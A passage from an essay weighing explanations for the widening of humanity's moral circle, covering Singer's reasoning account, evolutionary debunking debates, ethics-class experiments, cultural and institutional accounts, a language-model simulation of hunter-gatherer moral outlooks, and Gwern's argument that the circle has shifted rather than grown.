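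Singer also offers historical cases. In much of Europe, the state once confiscated the property of foreigners who died there. The French National Assembly abolished this rule in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Within a few years the Code Napoléon limited the change to foreigners whose own countries treated the French equally well, and France dropped that limit in 1819. Singer sees this as people reasoning their way past group loyalty and then past reciprocity. The sequence fits his view, but a government that wanted foreign merchants to invest would also have had a reason to end the confiscations.

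His other case comes from Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma*, a 1944 study of race in the United States based mostly on research done before the war. Myrdal observed that public discussion kept forcing people to compare their professed general principles with how they treated particular groups, and that the inconsistency embarrassed and sometimes distressed them. This comes closer to supporting Singer's claim, because it describes argument putting pressure on prejudice some twenty years before the successes of the civil rights movement.

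Child development provides weaker support. Singer cited the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that children's moral thinking moves from self-interest to group loyalty and then, in some people, to independent principles. Singer called this an interesting speculation. Marshall and colleagues have since found that younger children often include more beings in their moral circle than older ones do. Both could be correct, because Kohlberg was studying the reasons people give, but then his stages are little evidence about the size of the circle.

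### Why selection would tolerate it

When Singer wrote, more than a million people a year in Britain were giving blood without being paid or learning who received it. Richard Titmuss had asked thousands of donors why they first gave, and fewer than 2 per cent gave an answer that suggested self-interest. Singer asks why natural selection has not removed this kind of generosity. If it came from a broad feeling of benevolence, as the sociologist Edward Westermarck believed, people with the feeling should have left fewer descendants than people without it. If it comes from reasoning, selection could remove it only by removing an ability that people need to find food and avoid danger, and losing that ability would do them more harm than the generosity does.

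The explanation works only if people cannot have the ability to reason without the ability to see the case for wider concern. Singer concedes that selection would separate the two abilities if it could. He thinks they are essentially one ability, and that anyone who can follow Euclid's proofs can see that his own interests are no more important than a stranger's. He may be right, but people can see this and still not act on it. By Singer's own count, 94 per cent of the British population did not give blood, and he notes that some swindlers reason brilliantly. Selection could therefore favour people who follow the argument and then ignore it, without weakening their ability to reason.

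Feeling can also survive in the way Singer describes, because selection could not easily remove a parent's response to other people's crying children without endangering the parent's own children. So the survival of generosity to strangers is compatible with either explanation. Singer accepts Westermarck's point that growing communities drew more people into relations of gratitude and fairness, and claims only that reasoning also contributed.

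Singer uses contraception as a splendid example of reason mastering our genes, whereas Krasnow and Delton see it as an instinct responding to its usual cues in new conditions. Singer acknowledges that people who use contraceptives are still satisfying an evolved desire. Their success therefore does not show that reason could overcome an evolved limit on whom we care about.

### Universal benevolence

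Three decades later Singer returned to the subject with the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. They began with a problem from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who found two principles equally convincing. Rational egoism holds that each person has reason to pursue only his own good, and universal benevolence holds that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view of the universe". The two can conflict, and Sidgwick saw no way to decide between them.

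de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, try to break the tie by asking where each belief comes from. Selection would have made people favour themselves and their kin whether or not they had good reason to, so the fact that egoism seems obvious is poor evidence for it. Selection could not have produced a belief in universal benevolence in the same way, because anyone who acted on it would have spent time and food on other people's descendants. They conclude that people arrive at the belief by reasoning. As Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, an article that reuses their title, explains, a general ability to reason clearly helps survival, and people who have it can grasp truths that do nothing for survival.

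Even if selection cannot explain moral circle expansion, it does not follow that reasoning does, since the expansion could also come from religious teaching or sympathy that has spilled over. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, is also sceptical of the claim that selection cannot explain it. He notes that philosophers' opinions about which moral beliefs evolution can explain match suspiciously well with the moral views they already hold. He thinks confident claims that evolution could not have produced something deserve as much scepticism as speculative stories about how it did.

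In his main objection, Kahane grants the historical claims. Universal benevolence requires people to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what is good, so they have to add a belief about that, most obviously that suffering is bad. This belief has one of the plainest evolutionary explanations, since a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits favouring one's own children, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, which leaves no good for universal benevolence to count equally.

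This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to justify impartial morality by debunking its rivals, but it does much less to weaken the claim that reasoning widened the circle. If Kahane is right about pain, instinct supplies the conviction that suffering matters, and reasoning can still affect whose suffering a person counts, which is close to Darwin's view.

Crisp argues that egoism can escape debunking too. Selection would favour some concern for oneself and some for kin, so it explains pure egoism no better than pure impartiality. An egoist could add that a belief's usefulness is no reason to doubt it, just as the usefulness of arithmetic is no reason to doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. Andes (2019) argues in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* that benevolence is as open to debunking as self-interest.

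Singer pointed to versions of the golden rule in Confucius, the *Mahabharata* and the sayings of Rabbi Hillel and Jesus as evidence that different cultures reached the same principle independently. He thought this agreement would be surprising if ethics came only from evolved loyalties. Crisp replies that most of these traditions base duties on roles or reciprocity, which is very different from counting every being's good equally, and that an egoist could just as easily collect passages approving of self-love.

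Crisp has nevertheless moved towards de Lazari-Radek and Singer since 2012. He imagines two distant planets, one where people throw away something valuable for no reason and one where people sacrifice their own good for others without giving themselves any priority. The first group now seems to him more open to the charge of irrationality. He may be right, but very few people try to live by universal benevolence. Most people who send money to a famine appeal still put their own families first, so their concern and the strict principle may have largely separate origins.

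### Whether reasoning can move anyone

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason can direct the desires a person already has but cannot create new ones. An argument may show a donor which charity feeds the most people, but on Hume's view it won't move someone who doesn't care whether those people eat. If he is right, reasoning can sort people's sympathies and correct mistakes about how to act on them, but any widening has to come from the sympathies themselves.

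The psychologist Jonathan Haidt found evidence for Hume's view. He asked people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately said this was wrong. Many gave the risk of a disabled child as their reason, were reminded of the contraception, tried another reason and finally said they just knew. Haidt concluded that moral judgements usually come from fast intuitions, and that people mostly reason afterwards to defend them.

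In an afterword to the 2011 edition of his book, Singer answers with research by two other psychologists. Paul Bloom notes that by three months babies prefer faces of the race most familiar to them and that the preference remains strong in older children, yet many adults choose not to act on it and support laws against discrimination. Bloom thinks reasoning must have played a part in this. Joshua Greene scanned people's brains while they considered whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. The minority who approved of pushing showed more activity in areas associated with deliberate thought. Critics have questioned the validity of these results, and the case has little bearing on the moral circle because everyone on the bridge and the track is a stranger.

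A better reply is to accept Hume's point and look for a desire that reasoning could work with. People want to be able to justify themselves to others, and Myrdal saw how uncomfortable they became when they couldn't. Suppose a man wants his neighbours to think him fair, and he loses an argument in which he claimed that fairness should stop at the border. He now has a motive to change what he says, and perhaps what he does, even if he feels no more for foreigners than before. Whether reasoning can also change his feelings is still an open question in 2025.

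On this account, reasoning relies on the wish for approval, which is one of the social instincts. The account also implies that reasoning will be weakest where nobody demands a justification. A man whose neighbours all share his prejudice can get their approval without changing anything, and he may get more of it by cleverly defending what they already think.

### Does argument change what people do?

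Until recently there was very little direct evidence on whether teaching ethics changes behaviour. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior*, found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two economics studies of donations to student charities whose data he could reanalyse. Together they suggested no overall effect, though he thought the research too limited to support a conclusion.

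Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, then ran a larger test with Bradford Cokelet and Singer himself. In a 2019 conference poster about the project, they noted that Haidt's work, and Schwitzgebel's earlier work with Joshua Rust, suggested that philosophical argument might have little influence on everyday conduct.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior*, assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each student read a philosophy article on the assigned topic, could watch a related video, and then joined a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant. The researchers used records of what students bought afterwards, rather than relying on what students said about their diets.

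According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, which described the results before publication, meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent of meal-plan purchases among students who had studied meat ethics, a relative drop of about 13 per cent. The researchers saw no sign of a rebound in their two months of data. This is a substantial effect for a single class meeting and one article, although most of the meat buying continued.

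In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 730 students in three classes read and discussed James Rachels's "Basic Argument for Vegetarianism", and half of them also watched an advocacy video with footage from factory farms. Students again bought less meat. The article cites a 2020 study by Jalil and colleagues, which also found that students bought less meat after being exposed to material on the ethics of eating it.

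These results are evidence that moral argument can change what people do as well as what they say. The students were choosing their own lunches, and they changed their choices for the sake of farm animals, which show few of the signs that trigger parental sympathy. Instinct alone probably doesn't explain the change, because a philosophy article is an unlikely trigger for instinctive sympathy.

The article was only part of the lesson, however. Footage of a factory farm can arouse sympathy without persuading anyone of anything, and a discussion lets students find out what their classmates approve of. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior* acknowledges that the researchers could not tell which aspect of the teaching had influenced behaviour. Future experiments could usefully add a group that studied an equally well-taught defence of eating meat. If those students then bought more meat,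 the experiments would show that teaching persuades people, which is weaker than Singer's claim that reasoning tends towards a wider circle.

There is even less evidence on charity. The students who studied charitable giving served as the comparison group for meat purchases, and their lunch purchases don't measure whether they gave more to the poor. The older donation studies found no effect, but they could have missed one that was small or short-lived, and they examined ethics teaching in general rather than a single argument for helping distant strangers. An argument that reduces meat purchases may also fail to increase donations, since a student can order a bean burrito at no extra cost, but a donation always costs money.

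To explain centuries of change, the effect would have to last far longer than two months and spread from the students to people who were never in the classroom. The students also lived in a society where vegetarianism was already familiar, and their canteen sold alternatives. An argument that shifted one purchase in fourteen under those conditions might have shifted none three hundred years ago, when, as Singer points out, many Europeans found the idea of equal consideration for black people bizarre.

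The reasoning account also has trouble explaining the timing of moral change. By Singer's evidence, people in several civilizations stated something like the golden rule about two thousand years ago, and slavery outlasted those statements by many centuries. Singer thinks that reasoning makes progress likely in the long run, but he also writes that "history is a chronicle of accidents" when it comes to the timing and success of a questioning spirit. So something else is needed to explain why the changes of the last three centuries happened when they did.

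## The case that culture and institutions extend the instincts

Human genes can't have changed much in three centuries, and the golden rule was already ancient when that period began. But laws, markets, schools and newspapers changed in that time, so some writers credit them with widening the moral circle. On this view, people came to give moral weight to more beings because they copied the attitudes around them, or because they grew up in conditions that made it safe, and sometimes profitable, to treat outsiders well.

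### Copying the neighbours

In *The Cultural Evolution of Extended Benevolence*, Luco uses "extended benevolence" to mean behaviour, institutions and attitudes that treat the good of all humans, or of all sentient beings, as mattering to some degree. This does not require valuing an ape as much as a child. The definition covers human rights law, democracy, and measures such as Australia's 2005 ban on ape experiments that do not serve the animal's own interest.

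Luco's explanation comes from the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. They see culture as information that people acquire from one another, and it evolves as particular ideas and customs become more or less common. Part of this change comes from regular tendencies in what people choose to adopt, which Boyd and Richerson call transmission biases.

Frequency-based bias is the tendency to adopt whatever is already common. Luco finds it among governments, drawing on the political scientist Brian Greenhill's study of 154 countries between 1982 and 2006. Greenhill compared each country's yearly score for torture, political imprisonment, disappearances and extrajudicial killings with the previous year's scores of its fellow members in international organizations. Countries whose partners had good records tended to have good records a year later, even when he allowed for wealth, democracy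 and trade. He thinks diplomats absorb the norms of the organizations they work in and carry them home. But countries whose partners had bad records also tended to have bad records the next year. Copying the majority spreads brutality as readily as respect for rights, and it can't explain how that respect became common.

Content-based bias leads people to adopt an idea because of its content, including what they expect to gain from it. The political scientist Beth Simmons argued that people campaign hardest for rights when they badly want them and have a fair chance of winning. She expected both in countries partway from autocracy to democracy, where people remember repression and can now use courts, elections and a free press against it. In those countries, ratifying the international convention against torture was associated with an almost 40 per cent increase in the likelihood of improving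 by one step on a scale of torture. But the campaigners were largely demanding protection for themselves, which doesn't require caring about anyone else.

Animals can't campaign, so their protection depends on a different sort of appeal. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that a rule against something people find upsetting has an advantage over other rules. Laws against animal blood sports, which pet owners championed, were common in Europe by the late nineteenth century. A study of Scottish schoolchildren found that those who were attached to their pets also cared more about farm and wild animals. People had kept pets long before the nineteenth century, however. To explain the timing, Luco cites James Jasper and Dorothy Nelkin, who point out that as people moved to towns, fewer of them made a living by using animals. A clerk who was fond of his dog, unlike a farmer, didn't have to slaughter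 pigs for a living. If this is right, the sympathy was old, but the need to make a living from animals had kept it in check.

People also copy those who have prestige or success, which is a model-based bias. Luco's clearest example is a falling birth rate, which results when educated professionals tend to have few children and others imitate them. A habit of copying that once helped people to reproduce can now spread behaviour that reduces reproduction, and Luco thinks that concern for outsiders could have spread in the same way without ever benefiting anyone's genes. Moral campaigns have also used prestige directly. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), recount that British abolitionists supplied clergymen with ready-written sermons because congregations deferred to the clergy.

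Copying can make moral change sudden. A hundred families might all bind their daughters' feet, though one will stop whatever the others do, another will stop once one family has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, which waits for the other ninety-nine. Once the first family stops, all hundred eventually do. But if the second family waits for two others instead of one, only the first stops. Luco cites work that explains the end of footbinding in China by a cascade of this kind. Such cascades would account for some of what puzzled Singer about the timing of moral progress, since two societies with almost the same opinions could end up with very different practices.

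This still leaves the question of why people who evolved to tell insiders from outsiders would let anyone persuade them to include outsiders. Luco's answer starts with human tribes, which grew to thousands of people, most of them strangers who recognized each other as members by dialect, dress and ritual. Among two hunter-gatherer peoples, the Aché of Paraguay and the Hadza of Tanzania, the anthropologist Kim Hill and his colleagues found that shared rituals did more than kinship or marriage to promote cooperation between bands, such as sharing meat or helping the sick. A ritual thus marks a trustworthy partner, as a familiar face marks kin. People invent their rituals and symbols, so they can invent ones that cover a nation or a world religion, and Boyd and Richerson think liberal and humanistic ideologies might do the same for a "global village".

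Shared markers such as a dialect or a flag may explain nations better than they explain universal concern, because they work by distinguishing those who have them from those who don't, and an identity that covers all sentient beings excludes nobody. Luco uses sympathy to explain the wider concern, and holds that people feel more of it the more contact they have with others and the more they imagine others' lives. In a 1988 survey of some 300 people at two American animal rights demonstrations, 72 per cent rated things they had read as very important in drawing them into the movement. The survey covered only people who had joined a protest, so it can't show how many others had read the same things and not protested.

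### Wealth, schooling and the internet

Luco's broadest evidence comes from the sociologist Christian Welzel, who used the World Values Survey, a study of attitudes in about a hundred countries. Welzel combined answers to some of its questions into a measure of what he calls emancipative values. Respondents scored higher if they wanted children to learn independence and imagination rather than obedience, if they tolerated divorce, abortion and homosexuality, if they thought women should have the same chances as men, and if they wanted ordinary people to have more say.

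Welzel then compared the results with living conditions in samples of 60 to 80 societies. National income per person accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in emancipative values, average years of schooling for 64 per cent, and internet access for 67 per cent. Luco thinks internet access matters because it exposes people to lives unlike their own.

The three percentages add up to 188, so they can't be separate contributions. Rich countries tend to have good schools and plenty of internet connections, so any one of the three may only reflect the others or something else that rich countries share. The cause could also run the other way, since people who value equality are more likely to send their daughters to school. Welzel tried to address this by looking at change over time. In about 50 countries that the survey had covered at least twice over ten years or more, larger gains in emancipative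 values went with stronger rights for citizens and women at the end of the period. Even so, a third factor such as industrial growth could change attitudes first and laws later.

Another difficulty is that the survey questions ask about women, gay people and the freedom of one's fellow citizens, but not about foreigners or animals. A country could therefore score very high even if its people cared little about anyone beyond its borders.

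### Safety and threat

Luco emphasizes what people copy, while the philosophers Buchanan and Powell emphasize the conditions in which people grow up. Their model is the water flea. Some species of water flea grow spines and a helmet only if they develop in water that carries chemical traces of predators. This armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so fleas that grow it only when they need it do better than fleas that always or never have it. Biologists call such a trait adaptively plastic.

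Buchanan and Powell propose that hostility to outsiders works similarly, developing when people detect signs that used to mean danger from other groups, such as violence, competition for scarce food or unfamiliar diseases. But a band that attacks every stranger loses trading partners, marriages and allies. Hunter-gatherers traded over long distances and married into other groups, so selection would have favoured people who could be wary or welcoming as circumstances required. Buchanan and Powell first compare the mechanism to a toggle, then say a dial is more accurate, since a morality can be more or less inclusive and can include some outsiders while shutting out others.

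They conclude that inclusive morality is a "luxury good" that becomes widespread and stable only where people have overcome the harsh conditions of early human life. Widespread condemnation of slavery and concern for animals appeared at about the time productivity began to rise steeply in Britain and western Europe, in the mid-eighteenth century. On this view, inclusion requires prosperity and safety, but it also needs incentives to cooperate with strangers and advances such as literacy and better moral arguments.

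If safety and wealth keep the moral circle wide, losing them should shrink it. Buchanan and Powell cite evidence that racist and xenophobic behaviour increases in severe economic downturns, that people in war zones and failed states cling to their own group and distrust others, and that outbreaks of deadly disease lead to harsh policies towards immigrants. They add that belief in a danger would be enough to narrow concern even if the danger were not real, and that leaders who benefit from fear can persuade people that outsiders are carrying disease or taking their jobs. In a later chapter, they write that the recent trend towards inclusion "is not inevitable or perhaps even probable".

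The evidence supports reversibility better than it supports the comparison with fleas. A flea grows its armour as it develops, but the people who turned on immigrants during an epidemic were already adults when it began. A quick response to fear would explain their behaviour at least as well as a trait set in childhood.

Poor societies with a wide moral circle would be a more serious problem for the luxury-good hypothesis than rich, cruel ones, since the hypothesis doesn't imply that wealth makes people kind. Jains, Hindus and Buddhists practised vegetarianism long before the Industrial Revolution. Buchanan and Powell reply that it isn't clear these traditions valued animals for their own sake, since believers may have avoided meat to escape the cycle of reincarnation. That is possible, but the same doubt about motives applies to a European who gave up meat for his health. The hypothesis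 also fits badly with the finding that Ugandan children became more likely with age to say that strangers must help, while German and American children became less likely.

The plasticity model also creates a difficulty for the argument from the moral circle. If people evolved to be friendlier towards outsiders in safe times, modern concern for foreigners may be that evolved response, not evidence that an instinct has generalized to something new. Buchanan and Powell reduce this difficulty by saying that prehistoric attitudes to other groups were probably strategic. A band could welcome traders for their obsidian without caring about the traders' interests for their own sake. Strategic friendliness also doesn't explain concern for animals such as hens, which were never potential allies.

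Buchanan and Powell doubt that transmission biases can explain why inclusive norms won over so many people, and they give most of the credit to people's ability to examine and revise their own norms. Brownstein and Kelly (2019), in a review that shares the title of Buchanan and Powell's book, *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, object that the origins of markets, police forces and public health also need explaining. They accept that reasoning can produce new norms, but they think the abolitionists' apparently sudden success depended on customs and institutions that people had built up over thousands of years. The best-known attempt to trace one such history concerns the marriage rules of the medieval Church.

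### Cousins and strangers

*The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) begins from the fact that kinship has organized social life in most societies. In many farming societies, people married their cousins, lived with extended families and belonged to clans that owned land together. Someone who grows up this way does well by being loyal to relatives and deferring to elders, and has little reason to trust strangers or treat them by the same rules.

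Europe had customs of this kind until the Western Church, the branch of Christianity that became Roman Catholic, began to break them up. From late antiquity it banned marriage between a widening range of relatives, reaching sixth cousins early in the second millennium. The Church also ended legal adoption and polygamy and often required newly married couples to set up their own households. By 1500 much of Europe lived in small, fairly independent families. Schulz and colleagues, including the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, predicted that populations exposed to these policies for longer would now be more individualistic, conform less, and trust and cooperate with strangers more.

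"The Church, Intensive Kinship, and Global Psychological Variation" (Schulz et al., 2019) compares 24 psychological measures with each population's exposure to the Church and with an index of how intensive its traditional kinship was. For countries, exposure meant the number of years spent under the Western or the Eastern (Orthodox) Church before 1500, adjusted for later migration. For 440 regions of Europe, it meant years under the Western Church. Some of the psychological measures came from surveys and laboratory experiments, and others from records of behaviour, such as voluntary blood donations and the parking tickets that United Nations diplomats left unpaid in New York.

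Across countries, exposure to the Western Church had a correlation of 0.63 with a scale combining 17 of the measures, where 1 is a perfect correlation. After the researchers controlled for geography, 500 more years of exposure was associated with a difference of 0.8 to 1.15 standard deviations on four of the measures, including how far people trust outsiders relative to their own circle. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average country and one in the top sixth. *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019) reports that a country's diplomats were also more likely to get tickets, and less likely to pay them, if cousin marriage was common at home.

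The Eastern Church was also Christian but never adopted the broad ban on cousin marriage. Once the researchers controlled for geography, exposure to the Eastern Church no longer predicted the psychological measures. This suggests that marriage rules mattered more than Christian teaching, though fewer countries had been under the Eastern Church, so a moderate effect would be harder to detect. Religions with universal ethical codes had spread across the Old World by about two thousand years ago, but their rules on the family differed greatly. Zoroastrians, for instance, glorified marriage between siblings.

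Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish "unassailable causal links" without a decisive natural experiment, and the historical record does not contain one. Countries with long exposure to the Western Church also tended to become rich early, and the researchers could control only for differences they could measure.

Their comparison of immigrants' children partly addresses this worry. Adults who had grown up in the same European country, but whose parents came from different ones, tended to be fairer and more trusting towards strangers if their parents' homeland had spent longer under the Western Church or had weaker kinship ties. These people share police, hospitals and labour laws, so differences in present safety don't easily explain the pattern, and parents have probably passed some of it down. Prejudice from the majority could still explain part of it, because families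 who face more prejudice have more reason to distrust strangers. Buchanan and Powell also allow that attitudes can be passed down, and give the example of the American South, where, on one account, herders brought an ethic of honour and violent retaliation that outlasted the lawless conditions it suited.

It is less clear whether any of this amounts to a wider moral circle. The survey index of trust compares trust in foreigners and strangers with trust in family, friends and neighbours, so a country can score well because its people trust foreigners more or because they trust their relatives less. Jonathan Beauchamp, one of the researchers, says in *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* that the team doesn't regard weaker kinship as better, and mentions the financial safety net that close families provide. Brownstein and Kelly similarly worry that the economic and social forces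 behind greater inclusion have also disrupted communities and local attachments that matter morally.

Markets give people a different reason to be decent to strangers, because customers go elsewhere if a trader cheats them. Henrich and another group of collaborators tested this effect with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger. The stranger has said beforehand which offers he will refuse, and if he refuses, neither player gets anything. Buchanan and Powell report that people from societies with developed markets were much more likely to propose a fair division, while people from communities without them often proposed keeping nearly everything. Players also have a selfish reason to be fair, since a low offer risks losing the whole sum. Market societies may therefore teach people to expect others to refuse unfair terms, as well as to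 care whether strangers do well.

### Lost wallets in forty countries

In a lost-wallet experiment, the person who returns the wallet has nothing to gain except perhaps thanks. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at public and private institutions in 355 cities in 40 countries, and recorded whether staff contacted the owner. Some wallets held no money and others about 13 dollars.

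The staff reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it, according to the University of Michigan School of Information, and money made a report more likely in 38 of the 40 countries. When the researchers put about 94 dollars in the wallets in three countries, the rate there rose to 72 per cent. Scientific American reports that the results did not depend on the finder's age, access to a computer or whether there were witnesses or cameras.

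Switzerland and Norway had the highest return rates and China and Morocco the lowest, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site of the University of Texas. Defenders of the cultural account can point to this ranking, since nobody supposes that Moroccans are born less honest than the Swiss, while those who credit the instincts can point to the effect of the money, which was in the same direction almost everywhere. In a few countries the researchers also removed some of the contents, and people reported a wallet more often if it held a key, according to PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets*. A key is useless to the finder but valuable to the owner, so this suggests concern for a stranger and not just reluctance to steal.

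Acting on that concern took only a short message. The people who sent it were also on duty at an institution, and someone had just handed them the wallet. A passer-by who finds a wallet on an empty street is freer to keep it, and the experiment can't show what he would do.

### Differences and the capacity behind them

The main inference from this evidence is that culture must explain why people with much the same instincts differ widely in whom they include. The inference is sound if populations don't differ much in their inborn social dispositions. None of these studies establishes that, but the speed of historical change makes it a reasonable assumption, since large genetic differences in kindness could not have appeared between nineteenth-century Europeans and their great-grandchildren.

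But a comparison between groups can only explain what differs between them. Culture entirely explains why one child grows up speaking Finnish and another Japanese, but it doesn't explain why children can learn a language and cats can't. The spread of animal protection similarly depended on people who could already feel for a suffering horse, and abolitionists who drew the holds of slave ships counted on readers to be horrified. The cultural account could therefore be right about why people include more beings in some places and periods, while the view that instincts extend themselves could be right about why people can include them at all.

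This reply keeps a role for the instincts but does little to support the claim that drive-based care generalizes well. That claim needs the instincts to widen people's concern in most of the conditions they are likely to meet, but the evidence here shows the same instincts producing wide concern in some conditions and narrow concern in others. Buchanan and Powell cite studies in which oxytocin, the hormone that makes adults more responsive to infants, strengthens generosity within a group and also bias against outsiders, especially when groups are competing.

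Buchanan and Powell also consider a history in which human instincts began as more inclusive. If the earliest humans lived in tiny families that rarely met anyone else, selection might have made them ready to help any human, since nearly everyone they met was kin. Culture would then have taught people to exclude outsiders as groups grew and began to compete, and modern inclusion would partly come from undoing that teaching. Young children's readiness to say that anyone must help anyone would fit this history. Buchanan and Powell think it less likely than one in which early humans already lived in rival groups, because there is evidence of warfare in prehistoric societies and because chimpanzees, among our closest relatives, raid and kill their neighbours.

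### A simulated band of hunter-gatherers

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a small hunter-gatherer band to explore which moral dispositions would have survived in prehistory. They used a large language model, GPT-5-mini, to play each member, and instructed each agent to hold one of four moral outlooks based on Singer's expanding circle. Selfish agents cared only for themselves, though they did reproduce. Kin-focused agents cared for their families, reciprocal agents for anyone who showed similar concern, and universal agents for everyone.

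Each run began with eight agents, two of each type. They lost health steadily and regained it by gathering plants or by hunting, which was more likely to succeed when they did it together. They could talk, share food, rob, fight and have children, who always inherited their parent's outlook. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times in four settings and recorded which types still had living members after 80 steps.

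| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, outlooks visible to all | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk before acting | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Outlooks hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Universal agents survived in 12 of the 20 runs and selfish agents in 4. When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents did best, partly because they accepted help from universal agents and used what they saved for their own children. When the agents could not see one another's outlooks, universal agents survived every time. Zhou and colleagues explain that agents who help everyone never waste time working out whom to trust and never give others a reason to misjudge them, while reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative neighbour for a selfish one. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes killed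 each other as competitors.

The researchers conclude that broader moral circles generally do better in evolution, but the counts support this only loosely. Kin-focused agents survived most often in the setting with the most runs, and universal agents came first only when outlooks were hidden. Each of the other settings had only four runs, and the leading type was ahead by one run, or by two when outlooks were hidden. The agents were also following instructions, and a model trained on human writing may play a generous character the way such characters behave in human stories.

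Two features of the design matter more for the moral circle. First, the simulated world contained only one band, so "everyone" meant a handful of hunting companions, and a universal agent never had to choose between its own people and foreigners. Buchanan and Powell expect scarcity to set groups against each other, which could not happen in this world. Second, agents passed on their outlooks only by having children. They could not learn wider concern from neighbours, sermons or laws, so the simulation cannot test whether culture extends the instincts.

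## The case that the circle has shifted rather than grown

Instinct, reasoning and culture are competing explanations for the supposed fact that people give moral weight to more beings than they used to. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern disputes that fact in *The Narrowing Circle*. He argues that when a group enters the circle, people notice and call it progress, but when a group drops out, they come to think it never belonged there, often because they think it never existed. They therefore count only the additions, and the circle never appears to shrink. The groups he lists as dropped include gods, sacred animals, the dead and, in some times and places, infants and the unborn. He ends by asking whether the circle is expanding or shifting.

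### Gods and the dead

Gwern borrows a test from the writer C. S. Lewis, who used it to answer a man who cited witch-burning as proof that morals differ between ages. Lewis replied that people today have changed their minds about a fact, and would still want witches executed if they really believed that witches were using the devil's powers to kill their neighbours. In the same way, a man who stops setting mousetraps because he thinks he has no mice isn't being kind to mice. For each loss of concern, then, we can ask whether people who kept the old belief would also keep the old concern.

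The gods had a very large place in ancient life. In Herodotus, a messenger tells the Athenians that he met the god Pan on the road and that Pan complained they were neglecting his sacrifices. They take this seriously and make amends. Athenians today wouldn't, because they don't believe Pan exists rather than because they have decided his wishes don't matter. By Lewis's test, they have not excluded him.

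Gwern replies that most people still believe in some god, and that many of them treat their gods casually, which disbelief can't excuse. This is a better argument, although beliefs about what a god wants can change too. A Greek might have thought that Pan lost something when the sacrifices stopped, but a Christian who skips church seldom thinks that this leaves God worse off.

It is also unclear how much people ever cared about the gods' interests for their own sake. Gwern describes sacrifices as a way of bribing the gods, and in the old stories gods protect their temples by driving offenders mad and destroying whole families. People could make offerings out of fear or self-interest without caring about a god's welfare. Some worshippers surely did love their gods, but nobody knows how many, so the gods are weak evidence that the circle has narrowed. If many did, then on the atheist's view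 people spent thousands of years feeling gratitude and loyalty towards beings that did not exist. That would be awkward for the view that social instincts generalize well, because it would show that they can extend a long way and still attach to beings that aren't there.

The dead are a harder case, because everyone agrees that they existed. William of Wykeham, Bishop of Winchester, founded New College, Oxford, in 1379. According to the college's official history, its fundamental purpose was to pray for his soul. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, and ordered the college to keep only them if its income failed. Gwern quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, who wrote with a twinge of guilt that by then it had one chaplain and no clerks, and that its prayers for Wykeham had dwindled to two a year.

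A change of belief explains part of this. Wykeham wanted the prayers to help him out of purgatory, and a fellow who doesn't believe in purgatory can't think he is leaving the bishop to suffer there. But Wykeham also gave the college a great deal of money on certain conditions, and the college kept it. Whether that wrongs him doesn't depend on purgatory. Many people with no religion would feel bound by a promise to a dying friend to look after his garden. If they also think such a promise lapses after six centuries, they have made a moral judgement about how long the wishes of the dead should count.

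The English common law rule against perpetuities reflects a similar judgement. It prevents people from tying up property for ever through wills and trusts. The dead lose by this, while the living and the unborn gain the freedom to use the property as they see fit, so the rule narrows the circle at one edge and may widen it at another. Gwern doubts that future people gain. Benjamin Franklin left £2,000 to grow for two centuries, and by 1990 it had become about $7 million, so a law that discourages such bequests may leave descendants poorer. Either way, the dead now count for somewhat less, for reasons that go beyond a change in factual beliefs.

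Lewis's test also creates a problem for defenders of the expanding circle, because it applies to gains as well as losses. If people began to spare animals because scientists convinced them that animals feel pain, they learned a fact, and their moral concern may be no wider than before. Gwern suspects something similar of laws that look humane. The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, but he thinks this is because hardly any traitor could now seriously endanger the country, and he expects that a real threat would bring the executions back. Anyone who uses the test to exclude the gods from the losses must also exclude cases like these from the gains.

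### Infants and the unborn

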